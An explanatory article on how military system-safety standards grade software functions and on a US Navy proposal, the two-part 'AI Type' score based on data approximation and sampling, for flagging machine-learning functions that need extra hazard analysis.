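# Criteria for applying extra safety analysis to machine-learning software functions

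## How safety engineers grade software, and where learned functions fail to fit

System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how machines can hurt people, destroy property or damage their surroundings, and how to prevent this before a machine goes into use. For software, safety engineers list each function, work out what would happen if it went wrong, and give it a grade. The grade determines how much analysis and testing the function must go through.

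This practice developed around programs that people write instruction by instruction. Many functions now come from machine learning instead, in which a developer gathers examples, picks a general formula with many adjustable values, and runs a program that tunes those values until the formula's outputs fit the examples. A *learned function* is a software function whose behaviour comes from such fitting. Image recognisers are a familiar example. Parts of the ordinary safety process assume that somebody can read the program and explain what each line is for, but nobody can do this for most learned functions. This problem led to the idea of *extra analysis*, which is safety work on a function beyond what ordinary software of the same criticality receives. Engineers disagree about which functions need it.

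### Hazards, functions and the two analyses

US military work takes its safety vocabulary from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The standard's first version dates from 1969, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition of the 2012 text. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident (officially, a "mishap") involving death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment or the environment. For example, a robot arm that can swing while a technician stands beside it is a hazard, and the arm hitting the technician would be an accident.

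A *safety-significant function* is one whose failure or misbehaviour could contribute to an accident of any size. The Department calls these functions safety-critical if the accident would be severe and safety-related if it would be minor.

Engineers find them through a *functional hazard analysis*. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) describes the steps. The analyst first breaks the system into parts and lists every function of each part, including functions that appear in no specification but that the hardware could still perform, a common problem with off-the-shelf parts. For each function, the analyst then asks what happens if it does not occur when it should, works only partly or gives an unexpected result, runs out of sequence, or runs too early or too late. The analyst assigns a severity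 to each case and gives the function the worst one. Finally, the analyst traces the function to the software modules that carry it out and grades the function.

Engineers carry out the *subsystem hazard analysis* later, once a design exists. They examine one subsystem closely for timing errors, design defects, degraded performance and functions that start unintentionally. They also check that it meets the safety requirements it inherited, and they look for hazards that the design itself introduces. They treat the human operator as a component that receives inputs and produces outputs.

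### From severity and control to a grade

For hardware, the usual measure of risk combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from other pumps, but most software is written for one application, and the past failures of other programs are of little help in predicting its own. For software, the Department of Defense's standard therefore keeps severity but replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has over the hazard.

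Severity has four classes. A *catastrophic* accident could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. A *critical* accident could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, cause significant but reversible environmental damage, or result in a loss of between $1 million and $10 million. A *marginal* accident could make people miss days of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is *negligible*.

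Control has five grades, the *software control categories*. The numbering runs against intuition, since the lowest number means the most control:

1. *Autonomous.* The software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can reliably detect a fault and step in before the accident.
2. *Semi-autonomous.* The software controls the hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act. A display that tells an operator to do something immediately also belongs here.
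3. *Redundant fault tolerant.* The software issues commands, but a person or another system must complete them, and several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for decisions, with similar safeguards behind it, also falls in this category.
4. *Influential.* The software gives operators safety-related information, but they can avoid an accident without acting on it.
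5. *No safety impact.*

Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe this use of control categories as unique to MIL-STD-882E. Combining the category with the severity class gives a number from 1 to 5, the *software criticality index*:

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
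|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index carries a *level of rigor*, a set of tasks that the developers must complete. Index 5 requires no safety tasks. At index 4, the developers run safety-specific tests. At index 3, they test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code itself. The Department of Defense separates the index from risk. An index of 1 means that a failure would matter a great deal, so the developers should put more effort into looking for one. It does not mean that the software is likely to fail or that the design is unacceptable.

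*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) describes a hypothetical system from a Navy research project that illustrates how the matrix works. Two robots walk through a town to deliver hazardous and valuable packages to one particular person. Satellite navigation brings each robot close to the recipient, then an image-recognition function takes over to steer around obstacles and identify the recipient from a side view. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic, so only the first column of the matrix applies.

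If the robot hands over the package as soon as the recogniser finds a match, nothing can intervene, so the control category and the index are both 1. If the robot instead waits ten seconds, during which a separate badge reader can block the handover, the function moves to category 2, but the index is still 1. The function reaches category 3 and index 2 only if somebody has to confirm each delivery and several independent safeguards back up that confirmation. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that category 3 is the best available for a function that could cause a catastrophe and that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information.

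This exercise did not depend on how the recogniser was built. The Navy researchers looked for gaps in the functional hazard analysis of learned functions and found none in how it identifies safety significance. A learned function gets the same severity, control category and index as handwritten code doing the same job. The problems start at the next step, with the tasks assigned to that index.

### A coverage test for a program without readable branches

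Coverage measures how much of a program its tests have exercised. In the task table of the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, statement coverage applies at levels 1 to 3, the stricter condition/decision coverage at levels 1 and 2, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest of the three, at level 1 only.

A handwritten rule shows the difference. It lets the robot release its package if the face matches *and* the robot is standing still *and* nobody else is within two metres. The rule is one decision made of three conditions.

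- Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once. One test with all three conditions true can be enough.
- Condition/decision coverage requires each condition, and the decision as a whole, to come out both true and false. Two tests can do it, one with everything true and one with everything false.
- MC/DC requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests here: all true, and then three more in which a different single condition is false.

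The extra tests can catch mistakes that the all-true and all-false tests miss. If the programmer typed "or" in place of the second "and", the robot would release the package whenever nobody else was nearby. The program would still give the right answer on the all-true and all-false tests, but it would give the wrong answer on three of the four MC/DC tests. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations of true and false, but eleven tests are usually enough for MC/DC.

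All of this works because the programmer's intentions are sitting in the branches. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, they are somewhere else. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fitted values called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed operation, often one that merely replaces negative numbers with zero:

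output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, and the w's and b are the values that training has set. The code that computes this is short. It loops over the layers doing arithmetic, and the same code would run a network that reads road signs. No line in it corresponds to "this is the recipient", and a handful of photographs may exercise every branch. Replacing the weights with random numbers would ruin the recogniser but leave the code's coverage figure about the same.

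It would be difficult to count the zero-or-not step in every unit as a decision and cover them all, because there may be millions of them and no requirement specifies what any single one should do. The same difficulty arises more directly with another level 1 task in the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' table, which requires developers to verify that every variable and functional statement in safety-critical code has a predefined behaviour. Nobody defines a behaviour for an individual weight, because training sets its value to improve the fit.

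Nagy and Sivapragasam accept that testing every input is possible in theory for some designs, but judge that the computing time makes it almost impossible even for small systems. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different forms.

They conclude that it would likely be impossible to perform the full set of index 1 tasks for a learned function with catastrophic potential. "Impossible" is a little too strong for MC/DC. Testers can often run it on a network's code without much trouble, but the result doesn't show whether the robot can identify its recipient. Some learned functions also have readable branches. A decision tree, for example, is a set of nested if-then questions whose thresholds come from data, and an engineer can read a small one and test each branch. Even then, MC/DC would show that the branches work as coded, but not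 whether the thresholds are correct.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from a US scientific advisory body, makes the point more generally. For a learned component, data take the place of a written specification of correct behaviour. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Traditional code verification may therefore not be enough, and engineers have to rely on testing. The Department of Defense defines software as instructions together with data, so a network's weights count as software, but the analysis that distinguishes index 1 in the military standard is analysis of code.

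A system can still enter service with unfinished tasks. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, the Department requires it to record the software's contribution to system risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of the high risk. Paying for the tasks is a realistic option with ordinary software, but it may achieve nothing with a neural network, because nobody is sure what completing them would involve.

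In the absence of new analysis techniques, Nagy and Sivapragasam prefer to take control away from the learned function until it reaches category 3. The index then drops to 2, and the code-level analysis is no longer required. The benefit is limited because condition/decision coverage is still on the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' list at level 2, and it is no more informative about fitted weights than MC/DC is. A programme may tailor the list with the customer's approval, but removing a task leaves the question it was meant to answer unresolved.

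### Samples, populations and made-up data

Problems in a learned function may come from its data. For example, a supermarket till might use a camera to identify the fruit on its scale. Its *training data* are the labelled photographs it learned from. Its *population* is every piece of fruit that customers will put on the scale, in any light, including fruit that is bruised or wrapped in a cloudy plastic bag. The training data are normally a *sample*, or part, of that population. Even a large sample can miss some of the population. Twenty thousand photographs taken in two shops in June probably include no blood oranges, which are a winter fruit.

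A gap like this need not cause errors. Tomorrow's apples are also missing from the till's training data, but it will get most of them right because they resemble apples that were included. The National Academies describe the underlying assumption as a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. Safety depends on this assumption, which some learning methods have difficulty meeting.

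The developer might also fill the gap without waiting for winter by having a graphics program draw blood oranges. These pictures are *synthetic data*, training examples that a program generates rather than a camera or other sensor recording them. *Simulated data* are synthetic data from a simulator, a program that computes how a process would unfold, such as how the reading on the scale wobbles when a melon lands on it. Developers often mix sources. For example, the Navy researchers' robots learn from many synthetic side views, with synthetic buildings, lighting and rain, and from some real images of recipients.

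Synthetic data isn't necessarily incomplete, and real data isn't necessarily complete. The June photographs are all real but still leave things out. A million drawn oranges might cover every angle and season but be unrealistic because they are all shinier than any orange in the shop.

Either property could be a reason to give a function extra analysis, and so could the harm it might do or the technology it uses. Extra analysis takes expert time, and a large system can have hundreds of functions, so engineers need a test for deciding which ones to take out of the ordinary process. Nagy and Sivapragasam propose a two-part score based on where the data came from and how much of the population the data cover. Others start from the possible harm or from the technology.

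## The view that the origin of the data decides: a two-part score from US Navy researchers

The two-part score began as an attempt to help the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), the Navy organisation that certifies weapons as safe. NOSSA wanted policies and tools for learned functions before weapons containing them came up for approval. Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that nobody had published guidance on analysing the safety of such functions, and that the functions could not be certified without it. NOSSA funded the research, but the score is a proposal, and the paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not official policy of the Navy or the Department of Defense.

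Bruce Nagy is a research engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, California, and Gunendran Sivapragasam leads safety work on new technology at its Dahlgren centre. The third author, Loren Edwards, is an aerospace engineer at China Lake. They started with a table of the people who have a stake in the problem. The safety engineer knows that a learned function matters for safety but has no set of tasks to apply to it. The sailor who uses the weapon assumes that it is safe. The programme manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. Most of the remaining rows contain questions from NOSSA, including what code analysis could mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works.

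In the slides for their symposium talk, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compared a learned function to a person with a critical job. Both need the right training, and the most anyone can expect of either is a good likelihood of success. The researchers added that the comparison does not apply to traditional code. If a learned function's behaviour comes from its training, it makes sense to look for problems in the training material, and they use their score to do this.

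### The definition and the scoring rule

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards did not try to settle what counts as artificial intelligence. They coined the term *AI Type function* for a function that needs special investigation in the two hazard analyses, and they defined it by how the developer will build it. There are two criteria:

- *The approximation criterion.* The developer will build the algorithm from approximations of data. The authors' examples are simulations and synthetic data, which they contrast with "an equation that accurately represents real world physics".
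- *The sampling criterion.* The developer will build the algorithm from data samples that are a subset of the actual population. One of the authors' examples is training images that need clutter backgrounds, where clutter means everything in the picture other than the thing to recognise.

Each criterion is worth one point, and a total of 1 or more makes the function an AI Type. If A is 1 when the approximation criterion applies and 0 otherwise, and S does the same for the sampling criterion, the rule is:

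AI Type if A + S ≥ 1

| Approximations? | Incomplete sample? | Score | Extra analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes |

A score of 2 has the same effect as a score of 1, so the addition works as a logical "or". A function that scores 2 isn't twice as dangerous as one that scores 1, and the authors don't suggest it is. A total of 1 also doesn't show which criterion applied. The authors attach a different follow-up question to each criterion, so an assessor should record the result for each one as well as the total.

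An "or" rule makes it hard to miss a function that needs extra analysis. Suppose an assessor overlooks each criterion one time in ten when it applies, and that the two mistakes are independent. A function that meets both criteria will then be missed only one time in a hundred, because the assessor would have to overlook both. If the rule required both points, it would be missed 19 times in a hundred. However, the "or" rule produces more false alarms. If the assessor also awards each point wrongly one time in ten, about 19 in every hundred functions that meet neither criterion will get extra analysis they don't need.

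That is a reasonable trade-off for a safety screen, as long as the extra analysis costs much less than an accident. But the assumption of independence is optimistic. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the two criteria as two sides of the same coin, so an assessor who misunderstands one may well misunderstand the other.

### A question to go with each criterion

For the approximation criterion, the researchers suggest the *reproducibility question*: "Could another developer create a different set of statistics under the same conditions?" If the answer is yes, the function meets the criterion. If it is no, they say only that "maybe" the function is not an AI Type, so it could still be one.

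They don't define "set of statistics", but it is possible to see what they are after. Suppose two developers each have to write a function for how long a dropped package takes to reach the ground. Ignoring air resistance, both will use the same equation:

t = √(2h/g)

Here h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a drop of one metre, both programs give about 0.45 seconds.

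Now suppose the same two developers each have to generate ten thousand synthetic pictures of a rainy street. One draws drizzle and brick houses, and the other draws a downpour and glass offices. Both have followed the instructions, but their pictures will differ in average brightness and in how often a lamppost hides somebody's face, and recognisers fitted to the two sets will differ too. The Navy researchers are concerned with how closely such choices match the conditions the function will meet in use. They sum up the danger with the old programmers' phrase "garbage in, garbage out".

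The question is broader than the criterion it is meant to explain. Two photographers sent to the same street would also produce photographs with different statistics, so the answer would be yes for a recogniser trained entirely on real photographs, even though the criterion's own examples are simulations and synthetic data. This can raise the score from 1 to 2, but it doesn't change the classification, because the photographs already earn a point for being an incomplete sample.

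For the sampling criterion, the researchers ask for the size of the actual population. If the training set equals the population, the function is not an AI Type. They defend this rule with the simplest learning method they can think of, the regression line, which is a straight line fitted to measured points to predict new ones. They see no reason to use a line if every point that will ever occur is already on the plot.

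A cart with three speed settings shows the force of this. A developer measures its stopping distance as 2 metres at setting 1, 3 metres at setting 2 and 5 metres at setting 3. The standard fitting method, least squares, chooses the line whose squared errors have the smallest sum:

distance = 0.33 + 1.5 × setting

The line predicts 1.83, 3.33 and 4.83 metres, which is wrong at all three settings. At settings 1 and 3 the cart would travel 17 centimetres further than predicted. A table with three entries would be right every time, so using the line adds errors with no benefit unless the cart can also run at intermediate speeds that nobody has measured.

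The researchers therefore ask whether a function needs machine learning at all, as well as how to classify it. They say that traditional code should be the goal wherever it can do the job. They go further when they describe their two themes as how developers build learned functions and "why they need to be avoided in critical functions".

In practice, the useful test is whether anybody could list the population and, if so, whether every item on the list is in the training data. Comparing sizes alone is not quite enough. Three measurements all taken at setting 1 would equal the cart's population in number but leave out two of its three settings. For a function that uses a camera, the population has no known size.

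### Scoring the robots' image recogniser

The package-delivering robots belong to a fictional program, or "sandbox", that the Navy researchers invented to test their ideas. They adapted its technology, design and code from research under way at several naval commands. By 2021 they had finished analysing the design of its learned functions and were still building the software.

Two identical robots must deliver packages to the same recipient at the same moment. Two pickup trucks carry the robots part of the way, and they walk the rest, by different routes if necessary. The recipient will not wait after the first package arrives, so a late robot might hand its package to somebody else. Before the robots set out, a mission planner chooses the robots and routes. It uses several learning methods and then searches for the plan that does best in the worst case. Each robot has one neural network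 that adjusts how it walks and another that steers it over the last stretch and recognises the recipient.

The researchers wanted to examine many kinds of machine learning in one system, so they stretched at least one definition. They counted package theft, normally a security problem, as a safety problem so that they could study how the recogniser avoids thieves.

An assessor would score the image recogniser as follows:

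1. *Is it safety-significant?* Yes. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.
2. *Might it use machine learning?* Yes. The design calls for a convolutional neural network, a type of network that is common in image recognition.
3. *Will the developer build it from approximations?* Yes. Most of the training pictures are synthetic, and so is the clutter in them. Another developer could draw a different town. The function gets one point.
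4. *Will the developer build it from an incomplete sample?* Yes. The population is everything the robot's colour and infrared sensor could record on its way to the recipient, including people with a similar profile. No training set could contain all of that. The function gets a second point.
5. *What is the total?* The recogniser scores 2, so it is an AI Type function and needs extra analysis.

The developer could not avoid this score by discarding the synthetic pictures, because the sampling criterion would still apply. Putting a person in charge would not help either. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, used the same scenario to look for places where an operator could step in. Their operator can check the recipient by eye, cancel a delivery, abort the mission, or replace the learned recogniser with a traditional method. Only the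 last of these removes the learned function. The others may improve the control category, but they leave the training data unchanged, so the score stays at 2.

### Where the grading falls in the workflow

Nagy and Sivapragasam apply their score after the functional hazard analysis, when safety engineers have already identified and graded the safety-significant functions. They do not change those grades, because machine learning does not affect them.

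Checking whether a function is safety-significant before scoring it saves work. A learned function that picks music for the truck drivers might well score 2, but it would be dropped before scoring because it would not contribute to an accident. The researchers are not entirely consistent about this order. In their scoring rule, they tell assessors to grade every function that is a candidate for machine learning, but in their first recommendation, they limit grading to safety-significant functions that may contain it. The second version takes less work and fits the rest of their workflow better.

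The assessor identifies the algorithm planned for each of these functions and records the grade in the hazard-analysis documents. If the function scores 1 or 2, the record must also describe the specific algorithm that the developer will train. If that algorithm is a deep neural network, which the researchers define as one with three or more layers, the assessor must check whether there is enough data to train it. If there isn't, the assessor asks whether the developer considered an older method that needs less. The next questions are whether the function needs machine learning and how much autonomy it should have. A subsystem hazard analysis follows, with extra attention to data.

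The criticality index determines how much safety work a function receives. The score does not change the index but determines whether that work must include tasks designed for learned functions. A programme needs both because a harmless function can have a high score and a dangerous one can have a score of 0.

### Nagy's wider version of 2022

A year later, Nagy published a revised version on his own in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (2022), written for the officials who buy military systems. A contract data requirements list (CDRL) sets out the documents that a contractor must deliver, and Nagy wanted one of those documents to include the AI Type decision. He dropped the points and broadened the criteria but kept the same logic, so a function is a candidate if it meets one or both criteria.

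| | 2021 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation criterion | Simulations and synthetic data, as opposed to an accurate physical equation | Also averages, words that stand for values, and payoff tables |
| Sampling criterion | Samples that are a subset of the population | Also decision trees built from experts' answers |
| Result | 1 or 2 points make an AI Type | One or both criteria make a candidate |
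| Main use of the two questions | To help classify the function | To help justify using AI instead of traditional software |

Nagy's first new example of an approximation is an average speed, which can lead a function to calculate the wrong time. Suppose the planner assumes that a robot will walk 600 metres at an average of 1.5 metres per second and arrive after 400 seconds. If the robot walks the first 300 metres at 1 metre per second and the rest at 2, the average of the two speeds is still 1.5, but the trip takes 450 seconds. The robot arrives 50 seconds late and misses the recipient, who does not wait.

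Words can cause a similar problem. If "high" means any altitude above 3,000 metres, a function that acts on the word will treat an aircraft at 3,001 metres the same as one at 11,000.

The third example comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people do. A payoff table gives a value to each combination of choices. Nagy points out that these values usually come from expected utility functions, which weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a route has a 90% chance of success, worth 10, and a 10% chance of theft, worth −50. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If the chance of theft is really 20%, the expected utility is −2 and the route is not worth taking.

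These are real sources of error, but none of them requires machine learning. A handwritten route planner that uses average speeds would meet the new approximation criterion. In the slides for the same talk, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, Nagy (2022) limits the grading to proposed functions that may include an AI Type algorithm. This is a possible defence, but it would exempt the handwritten planner only if somebody had already decided that the planner was not AI, and the score was meant to avoid having to make that decision first.

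Nagy similarly broadens the sampling criterion. He keeps the ordinary case, such as a set of photographed facial expressions that may not include every expression a person will make in use, and adds decision trees that developers build by questioning experts. A tree with six inputs, each of which can take four values, has 4,096 possible combinations. If the experts have time to discuss only sixty of them, their answers are a sample, even though nobody recorded any data and no program fitted a model.

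There is a good argument for including such trees. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) discuss machine learning together with expert systems, in which people supply facts and rules and a program combines them to reach conclusions. They argue that in both cases nobody writes out in advance how the system should behave in each situation, so testers have no explicit specification to check it against.

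Kroll and Berzins also support the original sampling criterion because, like the National Academies, they argue that no practical data set can cover every possible event. Their support is not fully independent, because Nagy was the topic sponsor for the project behind their report, according to its executive summary (Berzins, 2021, in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology*). The project was mainly a review of earlier literature by staff and students at the Naval Postgraduate School. It did not settle how to check that training data adequately cover the real events that could affect safety. An assessor can therefore establish that a sample is incomplete but has no accepted way to tell whether the missing part matters.

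Nagy also changed the purpose of the two questions. In 2021, a training set equal to the population meant that the function was not an AI Type, but in 2022 it meant that the function did not need AI and that traditional code could handle it. If the answer to the reproducibility question is yes, the developer must now consider why one approximation is better than another and whether a finer one is possible. The planner's developer might, for instance, replace the single average speed with a separate speed for each street.

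The sampling criterion became less precise over time. In 2021 the samples had to be a subset of the population, but in 2022 Nagy says that training data are "normally" a subset. His slides shorten the criterion so much that it covers any algorithm containing data samples. Read literally, that would include the complete table of stopping distances for the three-speed cart, which is the kind of function the regression-line argument was meant to exclude. An assessor who wants a usable test should keep the 2021 wording.

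### Why a safety engineer might want this test

The score's two questions about data take minutes to answer, so it is a quick way to rule out some functions before a longer analysis. Nagy and Miller list 31 root causes of failure in AI systems and at least 15 weapon functions that might use machine learning, which gives NOSSA at least 465 combinations to consider.

Developers can also apply this test early. The 2021 definition concerns how an algorithm *will be* developed, and long before there is any code to inspect, a developer can usually say whether a simulator will supply the training data. In Nagy's slides, the grading is the first of fourteen tasks and belongs to the requirements stage. He includes it at all five of his levels of rigor, even the one that gives the least confidence. An early answer is more useful because the developer can still choose a lookup table or set aside money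 for real photographs.

Nagy complains that data scientists cannot agree on common definitions of AI. Nagy and Miller use a dictionary definition, under which AI performs tasks that normally require human intelligence. This definition is hard to apply to a network that controls a robot's legs. Most people would not say that walking takes much intelligence, but the network is learned, and the robot could cause harm if it fell over while carrying a hazardous package. With the data criteria, the assessor only needs to find out what the developer trained the network on.

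The best argument for the score may be the focused discussion that Nagy and Sivapragasam expect it to produce between the safety engineer and the developer. A safety engineer doesn't have to understand neural networks to ask where the pictures came from and who is missing from them. To answer, the developer has to describe the population, which is easy to leave vague when nobody asks.

The authors' claim that their criteria are "objective measurements" is less convincing, because they set no limit on how accurate an equation must be before it stops counting as an approximation. The formula for the falling package leaves out air resistance, which hardly matters for a heavy box dropped one metre but matters a great deal for a sheet of paper. One assessor might award the point and another might not, with no way to settle the disagreement. Elsewhere the authors more modestly call the definition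 a working one and a hypothesis.

### What became of the score

Green (2023), a Navy safety engineer at Dahlgren, presented Nagy's wider list of fourteen tasks at a defence engineering conference in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, and listed the NOSSA-sponsored version of March 2022 as relevant research. Green also told the conference that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning. The Air Force had drafted a revision in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on the subject. The draft included a separate, unfinished criticality index for AI.

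In 2024 Nagy was still working on the tasks with colleagues at another Navy laboratory. Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, combined them with AMLAS, a method for setting out a structured argument that a learned component is safe enough for a particular use. The combination is meant to help a commander decide whether to use a system in a particular place, partly by establishing whether the environment there falls within the distribution of the training data. The sampling criterion reflects the same concern, but here someone must address it in the field as well as at the design stage.

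The Department of Defense has adopted some of the vocabulary. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outlined an online course for safety engineers that covers evidence for completed AI level-of-rigor tasks and a "Safety Function Criticality Index" for machine learning. They do not mention the AI Type score in the outline.

The military standard has been slow to change. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the working group in charge could still recommend revising it, cancelling it or adopting a standard from outside government. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, OUSD(R&E), presents MIL-STD-882E as the Department's standard on its web page *System Safety Engineering* and lists the update as a task of that working group. Programmes that use the AI Type score today do so by choice or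 because a contract requires it.

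## What extra analysis a positive score brings

An assessor can score a function in minutes, but a score of 1 or 2 creates much more work for the developer, who has to justify using machine learning, justify the function's autonomy and answer extra questions in the subsystem hazard analysis. In 2022 Nagy organised this work into fourteen tasks, some of which involve counting features across the whole training set. A false alarm therefore wastes a lot of the developer's effort. Even for a correctly flagged function, the work is worthwhile only if it can find dangerous faults.

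### Two justifications

Nagy and Sivapragasam add three columns to the functional hazard analysis that record the grade, the reason the function needs machine learning, and the reason it needs its degree of autonomy.

To justify using machine learning, the developer has to explain why ordinary code is inadequate. If the function met the approximation criterion, the developer considers whether a programmer could build it by hand from the same approximations. If it met the sampling criterion, the developer considers whether anyone could split the population into parts simple enough to code.

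The delivery robots' navigation is an example of a split. Ordinary satellite navigation handles most of the route, which shrinks the learned recogniser's population from a whole town to the surroundings of one person. The recogniser still needs extra analysis, and the split adds a new way to fail because a separate function has to decide when to switch between satellite navigation and the recogniser.

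To justify the function's autonomy, the developer documents whether a person, or ordinary hardware or software, could check what the function does. If nothing can check it, the developer must describe its limits. The description covers the expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether there is enough of it. The developer also states whether outsiders will review the data and compare the success rate with those of similar functions in industry.

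None of these questions has a pass mark, and the developer who wants to use the function writes the answers. A developer could even answer the question about outside review by explaining why there won't be one. Because the answers are written down, though, a safety engineer can dispute them.

### A classifier with seventeen inputs

Nagy and Sivapragasam demonstrate the subsystem hazard analysis on a function inside the robots' mission planner. The function takes 17 *attributes*, or inputs, from sensors and people and sorts each situation into one of five classes: loading the robots onto trucks, driving, unloading, walking and delivering the packages. The planner uses the class to choose a "meta-model", a table of statistics from earlier simulations.

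Their example uses Naive Bayes, one of the simplest learning methods. For each class, the program multiplies the share of training examples that belong to the class by the frequency of each observed attribute value within it:

score(class) = P(class) × P(a₁ | class) × P(a₂ | class) × … × P(a₁₇ | class)

The method picks the class with the highest score. It is called "naive" because it treats the attributes as independent within a class. Suppose a truck stands still in 90% of the unloading examples and 30% of the driving examples, and the two classes are equally common. A reading of "standing still" then makes unloading 75% likely. A second sensor that always agrees with the first adds no information, but the program still multiplies by its frequencies, which raises the estimate to 90%.

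Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, warns against double counting. A smile moves both ends of the mouth, so a developer should not count the two ends as separate attributes.

The team chose Naive Bayes for the example because its simplicity keeps attention on the safety questions. They trained two other methods, logistic regression and random forests, on the program's 15,000 training samples, which came from simulations with randomly generated attributes. The safety questions are the same for all three methods.

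The hazard table looks much as it would for ordinary software, with one new column, "Focus", to group the questions. One group concerns the interfaces, meaning the messages, database queries and program calls that carry data to the function. For each interface, the developer considers what would happen if the data arrived corrupted:

1. Would the corruption produce variations in the data that the function needs more training to handle?
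2. If so, would the training examples have to become more complex or draw on different sources?
3. Will the developer consider these variations when choosing the learning method?
4. Will the function need many more examples?
5. Will it be hard to create or find enough examples of the corruption?
6. Is there confidence that the added examples will represent its effects?

If the message carrying the truck's speed arrives garbled, ordinary code can reject an impossible speed, but the classifier still has to choose a class from the other sixteen attributes. Its choice then depends on whether its training data included examples without a speed.

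The last two questions are hard to answer well. To get real examples, the developer has to either wait for equipment to fail or break it on purpose. A simulator can produce thousands of failures in an afternoon, but only the kinds its programmer thought of. The extra analysis may therefore lead the developer to add more of the synthetic data that helped get the function flagged.

The other group of questions concerns how the function receives data in use, which the Navy researchers call its *modality*. The data may come from several separate sources, as with the classifier, or from a single source with many attributes, such as a robot's camera. Some functions combine both, and Nagy considers these the hardest to imitate in training. For example, a simulator that blurs one image in a sequence has to blur the neighbouring images consistently.

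### Fourteen tasks and five levels

Nagy later put the first nine tasks into an *AI Development Plan*, a set of documents that a military buyer can require from a contractor. The remaining five tasks concern the algorithm and its results. The table shows which levels include each task and the stages at which the task applies under the most demanding level.

| Task | Part of the AI Development Plan | Stages | Levels |
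|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade the function with the two-part score | Justification report | Requirements | 1–5 |
| 2. Justify machine learning over ordinary code | Justification report | Requirements | 1–5 |
| 3. Justify the degree of autonomy | Justification report | Requirements | 1–5 |
| 4. Discuss good development practice | Best practices report | Requirements, architecture, test | 1–5 |
| 5. Run the Training Set Alignment Test | Measurement report | Requirements, architecture, code | 1–4 |
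| 6. Calculate source-to-attribute ratios | Measurement report | Requirements, architecture, code | 1–4 |
| 7. Discuss how to generate or collect data | Measurement report | Requirements, architecture, code | 1–4 |
| 8. Set aside test data | Test readiness report | Requirements, test | 1–4 |
| 9. Fill in missing-and-sparse-data tables | Missing-and-sparse-data tables | Requirements, design, test | 1–4 |
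| 10. Make a confusion matrix | None | Design, test | 1–4 |
| 11. Analyse detections against false alarms | None | Design, code, test | 1–4 |
| 12. Balance bias and variance | None | Design | 1–2 |
| 13. Complete the subsystem hazard analysis format | None | Design, code, test | 1–2 |
| 14. Discuss good practice for the algorithm | None | Design, code, test | 1–2 |

A *confusion matrix* counts how often the function assigned each label to each true class, so it shows whether the function tends to mistake unloading for walking. Task 11 measures how many false alarms the function produces as the developer makes it more sensitive. In Task 12, *bias* describes how well the function fits its training data, and *variance* describes how well it predicts data it was not trained on.

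The levels differ in how many tasks they include and how often developers repeat them:

| Level | Name | Stages covered | Different tasks | Total, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly confident | All five | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | Most confident | All except code | 14 | 26 |
| 3 | Confident | Requirements, architecture, test | 11 | 18 |
| 4 | Somewhat confident | Requirements, test | 11 | 14 |
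| 5 | Minimally confident | Requirements | 4 | 4 |

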